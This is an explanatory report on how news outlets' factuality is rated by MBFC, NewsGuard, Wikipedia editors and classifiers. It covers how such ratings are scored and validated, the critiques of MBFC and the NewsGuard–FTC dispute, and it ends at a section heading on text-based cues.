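# Rating the factuality of news publishers from citation networks and page text, and how such ratings are validated

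## What does it mean to rate a news outlet's factuality?

A factuality rating describes how accurate a news outlet's reporting is as a whole. It is usually a label of "high", "mixed" or "low", and sometimes a score out of 100. The outlet may be a newspaper, a broadcaster, a wire service or a one-person website. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a review site with a staff of journalists and researchers, had analysed close to 4,000 outlets by the time of *Predicting the Factuality of Reporting of News Media* (2021). NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists as raters, says it has rated more than 36,000 news sources since 2018. These ratings let a reader, an advertiser or a computer program judge a story by its source before anyone has checked the story itself.

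Human rating is slow, and lists of unreliable sites go out of date, so computer scientists have written software that predicts the label a human rater would give an outlet. The software uses the text the outlet publishes, the links between outlets, or both. Researchers train it on some human labels and test it against others. Labels used for either purpose are reference ratings, and mistakes in them affect both training and testing.

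### Claims, articles and outlets

The smallest unit a fact-checker can rate is a single claim. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, grades individual statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". For example, it gave a "False" rating to Facebook posts claiming that all McDonald's french fries come from farmland owned by Bill Gates. An article may mix accurate claims with inaccurate ones, so a checker has to read all of it, as journalists at BuzzFeed did for 1,627 articles from nine outlets. An outlet rating is coarser still, since one label covers everything the outlet publishes.

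One reason to give a whole outlet a single coarse label is that human fact-checkers can check few individual claims. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, collected PolitiFact's whole archive from 2007 to October 2024 and found 25,224 items, or about four a day. Human checks are also slow. Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*, cite an earlier finding that for some very viral claims, more than half of all sharing happens within ten minutes of the first post, before any human check is ready.

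*Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2018) proposes rating websites rather than individual stories. False stories spread mainly on social media, but they still need a website to host them. There are far fewer such sites than stories, and a site that has published falsehoods before is likely to do so again. Someone who has already rated a site can therefore flag its new stories as soon as they appear.

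Both premises have gaps. Some falsehoods have no publisher to rate, such as the claims that PolitiFact's archive attributes to a "Facebook post" or "viral image". A new site has no record to judge. Baly and colleagues assume, plausibly, that past conduct predicts future conduct, but they do not test this. This report later covers the evidence on how well an outlet's label predicts the factuality of its individual articles, along with the accuracy of automatic ratings.

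The main objection to rating a whole outlet is that the label is bound to be wrong for some of its articles. For example, if one outlet publishes 200 stories a day, two of them false, and another publishes ten, three of them false, the first deserves a "high" rating and the second a "low" one. A filter that followed these ratings would block the second outlet's three false stories, but it would also block its seven true ones and let through the first outlet's two false ones.

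A widely trusted outlet can still publish something misleading. In October 2024 the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast an edit of a Donald Trump speech that the BBC later acknowledged gave a misleading impression. Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026) describes the resulting scandal and also lists the BBC among the country's most trusted news brands. Viewers could not have learned from an outlet-level rating, however well founded, that this particular programme was misleading.

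The objection is strongest when researchers copy an outlet's label onto each of its articles and call the result an article-level dataset. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) acknowledges that article-level labels are preferable but explains that rating tens of thousands of articles by hand is difficult. Baly and colleagues accept copied labels for training, where some noise is tolerable, but call them "problematic for testing", where a wrong label makes the score wrong. Nakov, Sencar and colleagues also point out that a program trained on copied labels may learn to recognise the outlet, for instance by its house style, without learning anything about accuracy.

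The same mismatch also causes errors when software rates an outlet from a handful of its articles. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that a language model misrated five of 60 outlets when it judged them from newly published articles it had never seen. The researchers attributed two of the errors, on metro.co.uk and thepostemail.com, to samples that did not represent the site.

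Baly and colleagues describe the outlet's rating as a prior, a first estimate that should be revised using evidence about the particular story. The objection rules out treating the rating as a verdict on a story, but not using it as a prior.

### Factuality, slant, popularity and trust

Factuality concerns whether what an outlet reports is true, which is a separate question from its political slant. Nakov, An and colleagues (2024), in a later version of the same survey, quote a 1973 definition of bias as "imbalance or inequality of coverage rather than as a departure from truth". An outlet that reported one party's scandals accurately and ignored the other's should be rated both factual and slanted.

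Nakov, An and colleagues plot MBFC's ratings of political bias and factuality and find that outlets on the extreme left and extreme right score badly on factuality, while those in the centre score best. The pattern may well be real, but MBFC assigns both labels, so the plot cannot rule out that a reviewer's view of an outlet's politics influenced its factuality grade.

Popularity is easier to distinguish from factuality. Researchers measure it from web traffic or from surveys of which brands people used in the past week, and neither involves checking a story. Trust depends on what audiences believe, so it can change without any change in the reporting. The Reuters Institute asks people to rate brands from 0 to 10, counts answers of 6 or more as trust, and warns that the result is "not an objective assessment of underlying trustworthiness".

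A factuality rating is meant to be objective, unlike a trust survey. The idea is clear enough for a single claim, but rating an outlet requires deciding how many stories to check, which ones, and how much a correction makes up for an error. Raters also score conduct, such as whether an outlet corrects its mistakes or is open about itself, so a rating is partly a judgement of editorial process.

### Who uses the ratings

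Advertisers buy ratings to keep their spending away from unreliable sites. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, a hostile article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, describes NewsGuard's sales to advertisers. NewsGuard is now suing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, over this business. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) traces the dispute to a conservative broadcaster's anger at its score. On 6 October 2026 NewsGuard asked federal appeals judges to block a condition that the FTC had attached to the merger of two advertising groups, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

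It is harder to establish how platforms use the ratings. NewsGuard's *Microsoft Copilot Case Study* (2024) describes a partnership that lets its ratings inform the answers of Microsoft's AI assistant. *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard*, from the Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, reports that Microsoft's Search Coach, a tool for students, told them to check NewsGuard scores before choosing a search result, and that Microsoft later removed some of those references. It is unclear whether Copilot still uses the ratings.

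Researchers use ratings to measure how much unreliable news circulates. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) labelled links on the social network Bluesky by NewsGuard score, counting 30 or below as low-credibility and above 60 as mainstream. It could rate only 16% of the roughly 6.2 million posts that contained a link. Many of the rest presumably linked to pages that are not news, but the count also left out links to unrated news sites. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), which studies links on the messaging service Telegram, uses PC1, a composite score from 0 to 1 that condenses six sets of human ratings and covers 11,520 sites. The researchers called a site unreliable below 0.33 and reliable above 0.66. They chose these cut-offs themselves, and different ones would change the results.

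Fact-checking systems need ratings because they weigh evidence from the web. A typical system estimates whether each article it retrieves agrees with the claim and how much to trust the outlet that published it. Ratings can also be used to audit the sources a system cites. DeVerna and colleagues had language models with web search check claims that PolitiFact had checked, then looked up the NewsGuard score of every site cited by the GPT models among them. The GPT models mostly cited highly rated sources, and their citations leaned left.

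Ratings also appear in AI search. In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) upgraded its browser extension to show scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite, so a subscriber who gets an answer based on TASS, the Russian state news agency, sees 15 out of 100 next to the link. NewsGuard's own chatbot answers only from the roughly 12,000 sites it rates as generally reliable. A low rating therefore keeps an outlet out of the chatbot's answers, so an outlet-level error is more serious there than in a warning label.

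### How researchers score a predicted rating

Nearly all studies identify an outlet with its domain, the part of a web address that names the site, such as apnews.com. Software can collect a domain's articles and the hyperlinks from its pages to other sites. A citation network is a map of which domains link to which. The program that turns this material into a rating is a classifier, which learns from examples labeled by people to sort items into fixed classes.

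Those examples form the training set. Researchers hold back other outlets as a test set, because a classifier can memorise the outlets it was trained on. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) uses 475 outlets from MBFC: 383 for training, 43 for choosing settings and 49 for testing. With so few outlets, a lucky split can make a classifier look better than it is. Cross-validation reduces this risk by dividing the data into, say, five parts, testing on each part in turn after training on the other four, and averaging the results. The two methods can give different results. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* reports better figures for an experiment on one fixed split than for another averaged over five splits.

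The simplest score is accuracy, the share of outlets to which the classifier gives the reference rating. Its weakness is that a program can get most outlets right without identifying any that are rated mixed or low. In the 49-outlet test, the published scores for a program that always answers "high" imply that the test set holds 29 high outlets, 12 mixed and 8 low. That program is right 29 times out of 49, an accuracy of 59.2%.

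Precision and recall, computed for each class, show this. Precision is the share of outlets given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of outlets in the class that are given the label. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across classes, so the 8 low outlets together count as much as the 29 high ones.

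| Reference rating | Outlets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 29/49 = 0.592 | 29/29 = 1.000 | 0.744 |
| Mixed | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program never outputs "mixed" or "low", so precision for those classes is 0/0, which by convention counts as zero. Macro-F1 is therefore (0.744 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.248, or 24.8%.

Lopsided test sets like this one are normal. Among the 489 outlets with YouTube channels in *Predicting the Factuality of Reporting of News Media*, 63.0% were high, 31.3% mixed and 5.7% low, so always answering "high" would have scored 63%. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), the same constant answer scored 57.1%. A three-class accuracy in the low sixties is therefore little or no better than always answering "high".

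The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, as results in *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* show. Both classifiers rated outlets from their Wikipedia descriptions. BERT, a neural language model, scored 61.2% accuracy and 30.2% macro-F1, while an older method based on word counts scored 57.1% and 36.9%. The published scores imply that BERT labeled 47 of the 49 outlets "high" and the other two "mixed", one of them correctly. The word-count method found five of the 12 mixed outlets but misclassified some high ones. Neither found any of the eight low outlets, which users would most want to know about.

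Macro-F1 can mislead too, because an average can hide a large gap between classes. *Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) reports an overall F1 of 57.60 for one method, the mean of 95.00 on one class and 20.19 on the other. Macro-F1 also depends on the number of classes. On a larger MBFC set with a five-point scale, always answering "high" gets a macro-F1 of only 13.8%, mostly because the one non-zero F1 is now divided by five. A test set of 49 outlets is also small. Each outlet counts for two points of accuracy, and a score near 60% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way.

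Unlike these measures, mean absolute error penalizes a prediction that is two classes off more than one that is one class off. With the classes numbered low = 0, mixed = 1 and high = 2, it is the average distance between the predicted and reference ratings, so lower is better. Always predicting "high" is correct for 29 outlets, off by one class for 12 and off by two for 8, which gives an error of (12 + 16) ÷ 49 = 0.571.

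When ratings are scores rather than classes, researchers often use rank correlation. Spearman's version ranks the outlets once by predicted score and once by reference score, then compares the two orders. A value of +1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an outlet's two ranks and n is the number of outlets. If software swaps the second and third of five outlets, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. By comparison, Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found a real but loose correlation of 0.36 across 55 countries between the largest owner's share of news traffic and the pressure from owners that journalists report. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a program that marked every outlet 20 points too high would still get a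 perfect 1. An advertiser who applied a fixed cut-off to that program's scores could buy space on sites that the reference ratings rule out.

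## Who assigns the reference ratings, and do they agree?

Studies of outlet factuality take most of their reference ratings from MBFC and NewsGuard. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a separate list to guide which sources its articles cite. These raters weigh accuracy and conduct differently, and they cover different outlets.

### How MBFC scores factual reporting

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had reviewed 10,808 sources by July 2026 and counted 9,850 of them as still active, according to its *About This Data*. Researchers, contractors and volunteers collect evidence on a source, and the site's primary editor makes the final decision. Under MBFC's *Methodology*, a reviewer must read at least ten headlines and five full stories. Reviewers also look at corrections, ownership filings and the outlet's "About" page. Ten headlines and five stories are a small sample for a newspaper that prints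 a hundred stories a day, though reviewers may read more.

MBFC's rules set no interval for revising a rating. They changed on 1 January 2025, and the new version applies only to outlets that MBFC has reviewed since then. The database therefore mixes ratings from two rubrics.

Under the current rubric a reviewer gives each outlet four scores, all running from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), and takes a weighted average:

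score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

For the first component, an outlet gets one point for each failed check by an outside fact-checker in the past five years, or for each case of misinformation that MBFC documents itself, up to ten. Corrected errors do not count, and an outlet that promotes conspiracy theories or pseudoscience gets at least five. Sourcing measures whether stories link to or name credible evidence. Transparency depends on what the outlet discloses about its mission, ownership, funding, authors and location. One-sidedness covers omitted viewpoints, emotional language and propaganda. MBFC then turns the average into one of six labels.

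| Label | Score | Outlets, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0 | 135 |
| High | 0.1–1.9 | 5,228 |
| Mostly factual | 2.0–4.4 | 1,161 |
| Mixed | 4.5–6.4 | 2,749 |
| Low | 6.5–8.4 | 855 |
| Very low | 8.5–10 | 510 |

Suppose an outlet has two failed fact checks, a sourcing score of 2 and a transparency score of 1. Those contribute 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25, or 1.55 in all. If the reviewer gives it 1 for one-sidedness, the total is 1.65 and the label is "high". If the reviewer gives it 8, the total is 2.35 and the label drops to "mostly factual", although the outlet's record with fact-checkers is the same. (A 4 would give 1.95, which falls between the published bands, and MBFC gives no rounding rule.)

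Slant can change an outlet's label only when the outlet's score is near a boundary, because slant adds at most one point. An outlet with the worst possible mark for propaganda and perfect marks on everything else would total 1.0 and keep its "high" label.

The other weights have larger effects. An outlet with ten uncorrected falsehoods in five years but perfect sourcing, transparency and balance scores 4.0, which is "mostly factual". An outlet with no known falsehoods that cites and discloses nothing scores 5.0, which is "mixed". Few real outlets can look like either, since careless sourcing and false stories tend to go together. Still, a classifier trained on these labels learns about disclosure and sourcing habits as well as truth. MBFC adds that poor transparency typically lowers the factual label by one or two levels, so the same fault may count twice.

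The count of failed checks also isn't adjusted for an outlet's size. One failure counts the same whether the outlet published 500 stories in five years or 500,000, and fact-checkers mostly examine claims that many people have seen. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the BBC, CNN and CBS News "mostly factual", but rates the Border Counties Advertizer, a local British newspaper, and Grocery Dive, a trade site, "high". The small outlets may well make fewer mistakes, but they would also get a good score on this component if no fact-checker had ever looked at them.

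### NewsGuard and Wikipedia

NewsGuard's analysts sign a pledge of nonpartisanship. One analyst tests the outlet against nine criteria, writes a report with examples of any failure, and asks the publisher for comment. Other analysts and editors review the rating before publication. According to *News Reliability Ratings*, NewsGuard now covers television, podcasts and social media as well as websites, and promises regular updates but gives no interval. Some publishers fix their failures after hearing about them in advance, which raises their scores.

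NewsGuard rates outlets on nine pass-or-fail criteria, none of which concerns political slant. A pass earns all of a criterion's points. In the weights NewsGuard has long published, five credibility criteria carry 75 of the 100 points: not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content (22), gathering and presenting information responsibly (18), correcting errors (12.5), separating news from opinion (12.5) and avoiding deceptive headlines (10). The other four criteria cover transparency: disclosing ownership and financing (7.5), labelling advertising (7.5), naming who is in charge (5) and naming authors (5).

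Researchers usually treat a NewsGuard score of 60 as the pass mark. An outlet that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78 and pass, and one that failed the two heaviest criteria would score exactly 60. Outlets that repeatedly publish falsehoods usually fail on corrections or headlines too, so the scores work better in practice than this arithmetic suggests. Still, a pass does not guarantee that NewsGuard found an outlet's content accurate, and a researcher who needs to know that would need to check the false-content criterion itself.

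Wikipedia's list of perennial sources summarises past arguments among volunteer editors over whether particular outlets can support statements in articles. It has no rubric or score. Editors sort sources into "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", the last for outlets they discourage citing in almost all cases, and they blacklist some sites. An entry changes when a new discussion reaches a different result. The list covers only a few hundred sources because an outlet enters it only after editors have argued about it, so an outlet's absence is not evidence about its quality. Editors can also rate an outlet differently by subject. They judge Fox News's coverage of politics and science more harshly than its other reporting, a distinction that a single MBFC label or NewsGuard score cannot show.

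### Turning six labels into three

Most classifiers predict three classes, and MBFC has six labels. "Very high" joins "high" and "very low" joins "low" without much argument. "Mostly factual" could go either way, and the choice changes both the class sizes and the company that well-known outlets keep. Applied to MBFC's July 2026 counts, the options look like this:

| Treatment of "mostly factual" | High | Mixed | Low |
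|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as high | 61.3% | 25.8% | 12.8% |
| Counted as mixed | 50.4% | 36.8% | 12.8% |
| Left out | 56.6% | 29.0% | 14.4% |

A program that always answers "high" would be 61% accurate under the first treatment and 50% accurate under the second, so two studies can report different accuracies for equally good classifiers. The BBC and CNN share a class with the Associated Press under the first treatment, but with Channel One Russia and China Global Television Network, state broadcasters that MBFC rates "mixed", under the second. Anyone comparing results across papers needs to know which treatment each one used. Some datasets avoid the problem by keeping a five-point scale.

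Studies that sort outlets into two classes also define "unreliable" differently. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* counts an outlet as unreliable if NewsGuard scores it below 60 or, in a parallel analysis, if MBFC rates it "low" or "very low", so it doesn't count "mixed" outlets as unreliable. Cinelli and colleagues' heavily cited 2020 study of COVID-19 posts, quoted in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), instead used MBFC's "questionable" category. MBFC can put an outlet in that category for extreme bias or a complete lack of transparency alone.

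Others use MBFC's separate credibility rating. It adds up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for political balance, and up to three for web traffic and age, then subtracts points for outlets in countries without press freedom. Six points or more is "high credibility". A young site with little traffic and a "high" factual label gets six points if MBFC considers it politically balanced, but four, or "medium credibility", if MBFC places it on the left or right. Slant and popularity affect this rating much more than they affect the factual score, so researchers who swap one field for the other change what they measure.

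### Six sets of ratings compared

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) tested whether human raters agree. They gathered six sets of ratings, rescaled each to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and compared each pair of sets on the domains rated in both.

| Set | Who judges | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Staff journalists, nine criteria | 8,178 |
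| Lasser and colleagues | Researchers merging lists that media and fact-checking groups had compiled | 4,767 |
| MBFC | Reviewers and one primary editor | 3,216 |
| Iffy index | Taken from MBFC's low-credibility outlets | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | At least three analysts per article, balanced between left, centre and right | 283 |
| Professional fact-checkers | Eight people rating how much they trust each outlet | 60 |

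The pairwise correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and from 0.32 to 0.90 by Spearman's rank method. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two raters have in common, which is about 10% for the weakest pair and about 74% for the strongest. Lin and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is fair for most of the range but generous for the bottom.

Some of the weakness comes from the Iffy index, which lists only bad outlets. Lin and colleagues turned it into a rating by giving 0 to each listed domain and 1 to the 10,132 others, including those its compilers had never assessed. The conspiracy site whatdoesitmean.com therefore scores 1 on Iffy, against 0.11 from MBFC and 0 from the fact-checkers.

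The raters agree much more on how outlets rank than on what scores they should get. Four-fifths of the domains the fact-checkers rated score below 0.60, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Part of that gap arises because the sets include different outlets. The fact-checkers' 60 were 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan ones and 18 that publish fake news. Whatever the cause, a cut-off that suits one set will misclassify outlets in another, and an estimate of how much misinformation circulates depends on whose scores the researcher uses.

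Almost any two sensible raters will correlate highly on a sample like these 60 outlets, which runs from National Public Radio to outright hoax sites, because the extremes are easy to rate. The scores differ more for the partisan outlets in between. Common Dreams, a progressive site, gets 0.75 from MBFC, 0.60 from Ad Fontes and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Raw Story, also on the left, gets 0.58, 0.53 and 0.10. Breitbart, on the right, gets 0.50, 0.51 and 0.18.

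Lin and colleagues publish scores for six partisan outlets (HuffPost, Fox News, Breitbart, Newsmax, Common Dreams and Raw Story). The rank correlation between MBFC and the fact-checkers, computed from those scores, is about 0.15. The sample is small and the paper chose it for illustration, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the headline correlations overstate how much two raters would agree about an outlet whose rating was in doubt.

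### How PC1 combines them

No set of ratings covers every publisher, so Lin and colleagues merged them into a composite score, PC1, that many later studies use as a reference. Three of the six raters score more than one quality, and the researchers added averages and minimums of those scores. The resulting table had 16 columns of ratings, and most of its cells were empty.

They filled the gaps with gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that here predicts one rater's missing score from the other raters' scores. They ran this many times with different settings and kept the completed table in which the raters correlated most strongly on average. Principal component analysis then gave the weighted mix of columns that varies most across the domains. This mix, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 68% of the variation in the completed table.

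Fact-checkers supplied only 60 of the 11,520 values in the fact-checker column, and the method predicted the other 11,460. Choosing the table with the highest agreement also biases the result towards agreement, so the original correlations, from before this step, are the better ones to cite. The method did recover known values reasonably well when Lin and colleagues hid them in simulations. Giving popular domains more weight barely changed the correlations.

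PC1 is also partly a measure of political balance. Two of the 16 columns are MBFC's and Ad Fontes's ratings of how unbiased an outlet is, and four more combine those ratings with accuracy or reliability. At least six columns therefore score outlets higher for being near the political centre, so using PC1 to test whether partisan outlets are less reliable is partly circular.

Lin and colleagues left NewsGuard's ratings out of the scores they released because NewsGuard sells its ratings and does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them. They report very similar results with NewsGuard included. The public scores that other researchers use therefore combine only five of the six sets, and one of those, Iffy, is derived from another, MBFC.

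Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, MSNBC 0.59, Fox News 0.53, the Daily Caller 0.47, Daily Kos 0.41, Breitbart 0.30 and the health-conspiracy site Natural News 0.00. Under the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.66 used in the study of Telegram links, Breitbart counts as unreliable, while MSNBC, Fox News, the Daily Caller and Daily Kos count as neither reliable nor unreliable. Excluding the middle group makes the test cleaner, but it also removes the outlets that raters disagree about most.

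### Does agreement show accuracy?

Lin and colleagues suggest that because raters with different criteria reach similar rankings, the differences between outlets "may be veridical". The raters could also agree because they draw on the same evidence or share an idea of what respectable journalism looks like.

Some of the evidence these ratings share is documented. Iffy copies MBFC's ratings. The most heavily weighted component of MBFC's factual score depends on published checks by members of the International Fact-Checking Network, a body at the Poynter Institute that accredits fact-checkers. The eight fact-checkers in the comparison came from the same network. The set by Lasser and colleagues merges lists from other media and fact-checking organisations. The six sets of ratings therefore amount to fewer than six independent opinions, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

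Shared assumptions are harder to identify. Every reviewer who rates Reuters already knows its reputation, and may treat a lapse as an isolated mistake there but as part of a pattern at an obscure site. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all their sources would carry over into PC1. The same doubt applies when language models agree with these raters, since the ratings were probably in the models' training data.

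A study could distinguish between these explanations by drawing stories at random from many outlets, checking them for errors without knowing who published them, and comparing each outlet's error rate with its rating. None of the six sets of ratings is based on such a count. Ad Fontes comes nearest, because its analysts rate individual articles, but their scores are still judgements of reliability. Agreement between raters makes it unlikely that any one rater's ranking is arbitrary or merely personal, but until someone runs such a study at scale, we won't know whether the whole group is wrong in the same direction.

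### The case against MBFC

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that researchers should abandon MBFC. To see how widely its labels are used, they started from papers that mention MBFC, followed citations in both directions, and scanned the text of every paper they could obtain. They found MBFC in 372 of 10,642 papers (3.5%), and in 263 of the 4,051 that mention misinformation. Some of the 372 may mention MBFC only in passing. The search could also miss uses of MBFC, because many papers had no accessible text and some studies use its labels through composite scores such as PC1 without naming it. Of the 32 most-cited papers on their list, eight develop methods for detecting misinformation, so flaws in the labels would affect the resulting software.

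Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues first object to who does the rating. Papers commonly describe MBFC as an independent fact-checking organisation or as a team of researchers and journalists, a description that Lin and colleagues also use. MBFC's own "About" page, as Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues quote it, describes a company that Dave Van Zandt solely owns and operates. He makes all final editorial decisions, is not a journalist, and worked in occupational rehabilitation. They call the site "one person's hobby", which understates the role of the volunteers and contractors who gather evidence, but the final judgement is indeed Van Zandt's. They found no paper that described MBFC in these terms and then defended using it.

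The critics also object to the rubric. MBFC does not explain why failed fact checks weigh 40% and sourcing 25%, or why the "high" band is narrower than the "mostly factual" one. Users can download only the labels, so nobody outside MBFC can recalculate a rating or choose different bands. The factual score also depends on one-sidedness, which in the critics' view makes centrist reporting more factual by definition. MBFC rewrote the rubric in 2025. Either reviewers apply the new version faithfully, and ratings from before and after the change are not comparable, or they do not, and the published rubric does not describe how ratings are made. Most of the papers in the sample predate the change.

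Much of the critique concerns MBFC's separate left–right score and bears only indirectly on factuality. For example, economic ideology makes up 35% of that score, with government ownership of industry at the far left. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues point out that propaganda for Saudi Arabia, where a state company extracts the oil, should therefore lean left, yet MBFC rates Arab News right of centre and never mentions economics in its write-up. This is good evidence that reviewers do not follow the rubric exactly, but weaker evidence that Arab News's "mixed" factual label is wrong.

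The critics never compare MBFC's factual labels with an outside measure of accuracy, such as error rates in sampled stories. They object instead to its procedure, its politics and the origins of its ratings. They attribute the agreement that Lin and colleagues found to a shared ideology. They argue that MBFC, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes all "aim for neutrality by sampling average people", and that average people have absorbed decades of conservative campaigning against the press. That description fits Ad Fontes loosely and does not fit NewsGuard, which employs journalists to apply written criteria. Shared ideology and real accuracy would also both produce high correlations, so the correlations are not evidence for the critics' explanation over accuracy.

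The best defense of MBFC is that a badly justified procedure can still give useful rankings. Weights of 30% or 50% instead of 40% would leave most outlets' positions unchanged if outlets that fail fact checks also tend to source badly and hide their owners. The slant component accounts for at most one point in ten, which partly answers the charge of centrism for the factual label, but not for the credibility rating. MBFC's scores also agree with those of raters who have other owners and methods, which would be surprising if MBFC's scores were only Van Zandt's opinions.

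This defence covers coarse uses, such as separating Reuters from Natural News. It does little to justify finer ones, such as treating the line between "high" and "mostly factual" as fact and ranking two classifiers by a few points of accuracy across it. MBFC claims less for its ratings than many of its users do. It calls them structured human assessments and says they are not scientifically conclusive. It also says that a "2026 citation study" found it in 372 scholarly papers, 263 of them on misinformation. Those figures match the critics' exactly, but MBFC's page does not mention that the critics advised researchers to stop using its ratings.

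### Charges of political bias

Media Bias/Fact Check rates more outlets as low-credibility on the right (1,231) than on the left (527). It attributes this mainly to readers submitting more right-leaning sites for review. It also cites networks of more than 1,000 right-leaning sites that pose as local news, and the amount of false content about vaccines, climate and elections.

If MBFC rates more outlets on one side, that can explain a larger number of low-credibility outlets there, but not a larger share. Among outlets that MBFC places clearly to one side, roughly 30% of those on the right and 16% of those on the left have low credibility. These shares are approximate because the low-credibility outlets counted on the two sides make up only 1,758 of MBFC's 3,160. Some of the gap comes from the credibility formula, which gives fewer points to outlets further from the centre. MBFC puts about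 half of its right-of-centre outlets in the outer band, compared with fewer than a third of its left-of-centre ones.

An imbalance like this shows bias only if outlets on both sides are equally accurate, and the ratings alone cannot establish that. Critics of MBFC disagree about the direction of any bias. Conservatives object that raters punish the right, while Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object that MBFC presents a conservative idea, the "liberal media", as if it were data.

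Complaints about NewsGuard have gone much further, because advertisers act on its scores. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, wrote that it had led collusive advertising boycotts against conservative media, and later that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard answers that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have attacked it, and sometimes sued it, over low scores. The account by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* follows what came next:

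- In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records on its methods, journalistic work and communications, going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages and then asked the agency to withdraw the order.
- In February 2026 it sued, alleging that the FTC was retaliating against protected speech. The suit also attacked the Omnicom merger condition, which in effect barred that advertising group from using the ratings.
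- In April the FTC dropped its demand. It had just settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and the settlement stops them from steering advertisers' money by views on the accuracy or standards of news outlets unless the advertiser explicitly asks.
- The same month Judge Dabney Friedrich refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, finding no proof of irreparable harm. She left it free to ask again, and it appealed at once.

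The judge had earlier called the FTC's subpoenas "exceedingly broad", according to Law360's *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*, so her refusal did not mean she endorsed the investigation. At the October appeal hearing, the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and the merger condition had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No news of a ruling had appeared by early December.

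The court is considering what the government may do to a company whose opinions it dislikes, and whether NewsGuard can prove an injury, so the case will not show whether the ratings are biased. The FTC has not published a test of the scores.

Better evidence comes from asking people of different politics to rate the same outlets. If expert scores mainly reflected raters' left-leaning views, a politically balanced panel should rank outlets differently. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about a thousand Americans how much they trusted the 60 outlets that the eight fact-checkers rated. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the public's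 ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers'.

That result is evidence against the simplest criticism, that ranking mainstream outlets above hyperpartisan ones only reflects partisan bias. It is weaker evidence about the order of outlets within each group, and many of those 60 outlets are again easy cases. Lay panelists also rate how much they trust an outlet, not how accurate it is.

People tended to distrust sites they had not heard of. When Pennycook and Rand removed the ratings of people who did not know an outlet, the panel became much worse at telling good outlets from bad. The panel had done well partly because the fake-news sites in the sample were obscure, so it would probably also give low ratings to an honest outlet that was new and equally obscure.

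## What can the text of an outlet's pages reveal?

Software that rates outlets from the text of their pages can cover obscure sites that no fact-checker has examined and that a public panel would distrust only because they are unfamiliar. But how an outlet writes is only indirect evidence of whether it reports accurately.

### From articles to an outlet

Most text-based systems follow the same four steps. They download a sample of an outlet's articles, turn each article into a list of numbers, combine the lists into one description of the outlet, and pass that description to a classifier.

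The combining step is usually a plain average. Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2020) defend averaging in *What Was Written vs. Who Read It* because a few unusual articles should not change the picture of an outlet. That reasoning suits political slant, which tends to run through everything an outlet publishes, better than it suits factuality. If a site runs 90 accurate stories copied from a news agency and ten invented ones, its average will look much like an honest site's, even though the invented stories are the reason to distrust it. Classifying each article and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because 90 of the 100 articles are accurate. A better option is to record the share of articles judged inaccurate (here 10%) and let the classifier learn how large a share is too large.

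### The hand-made cues of 2018

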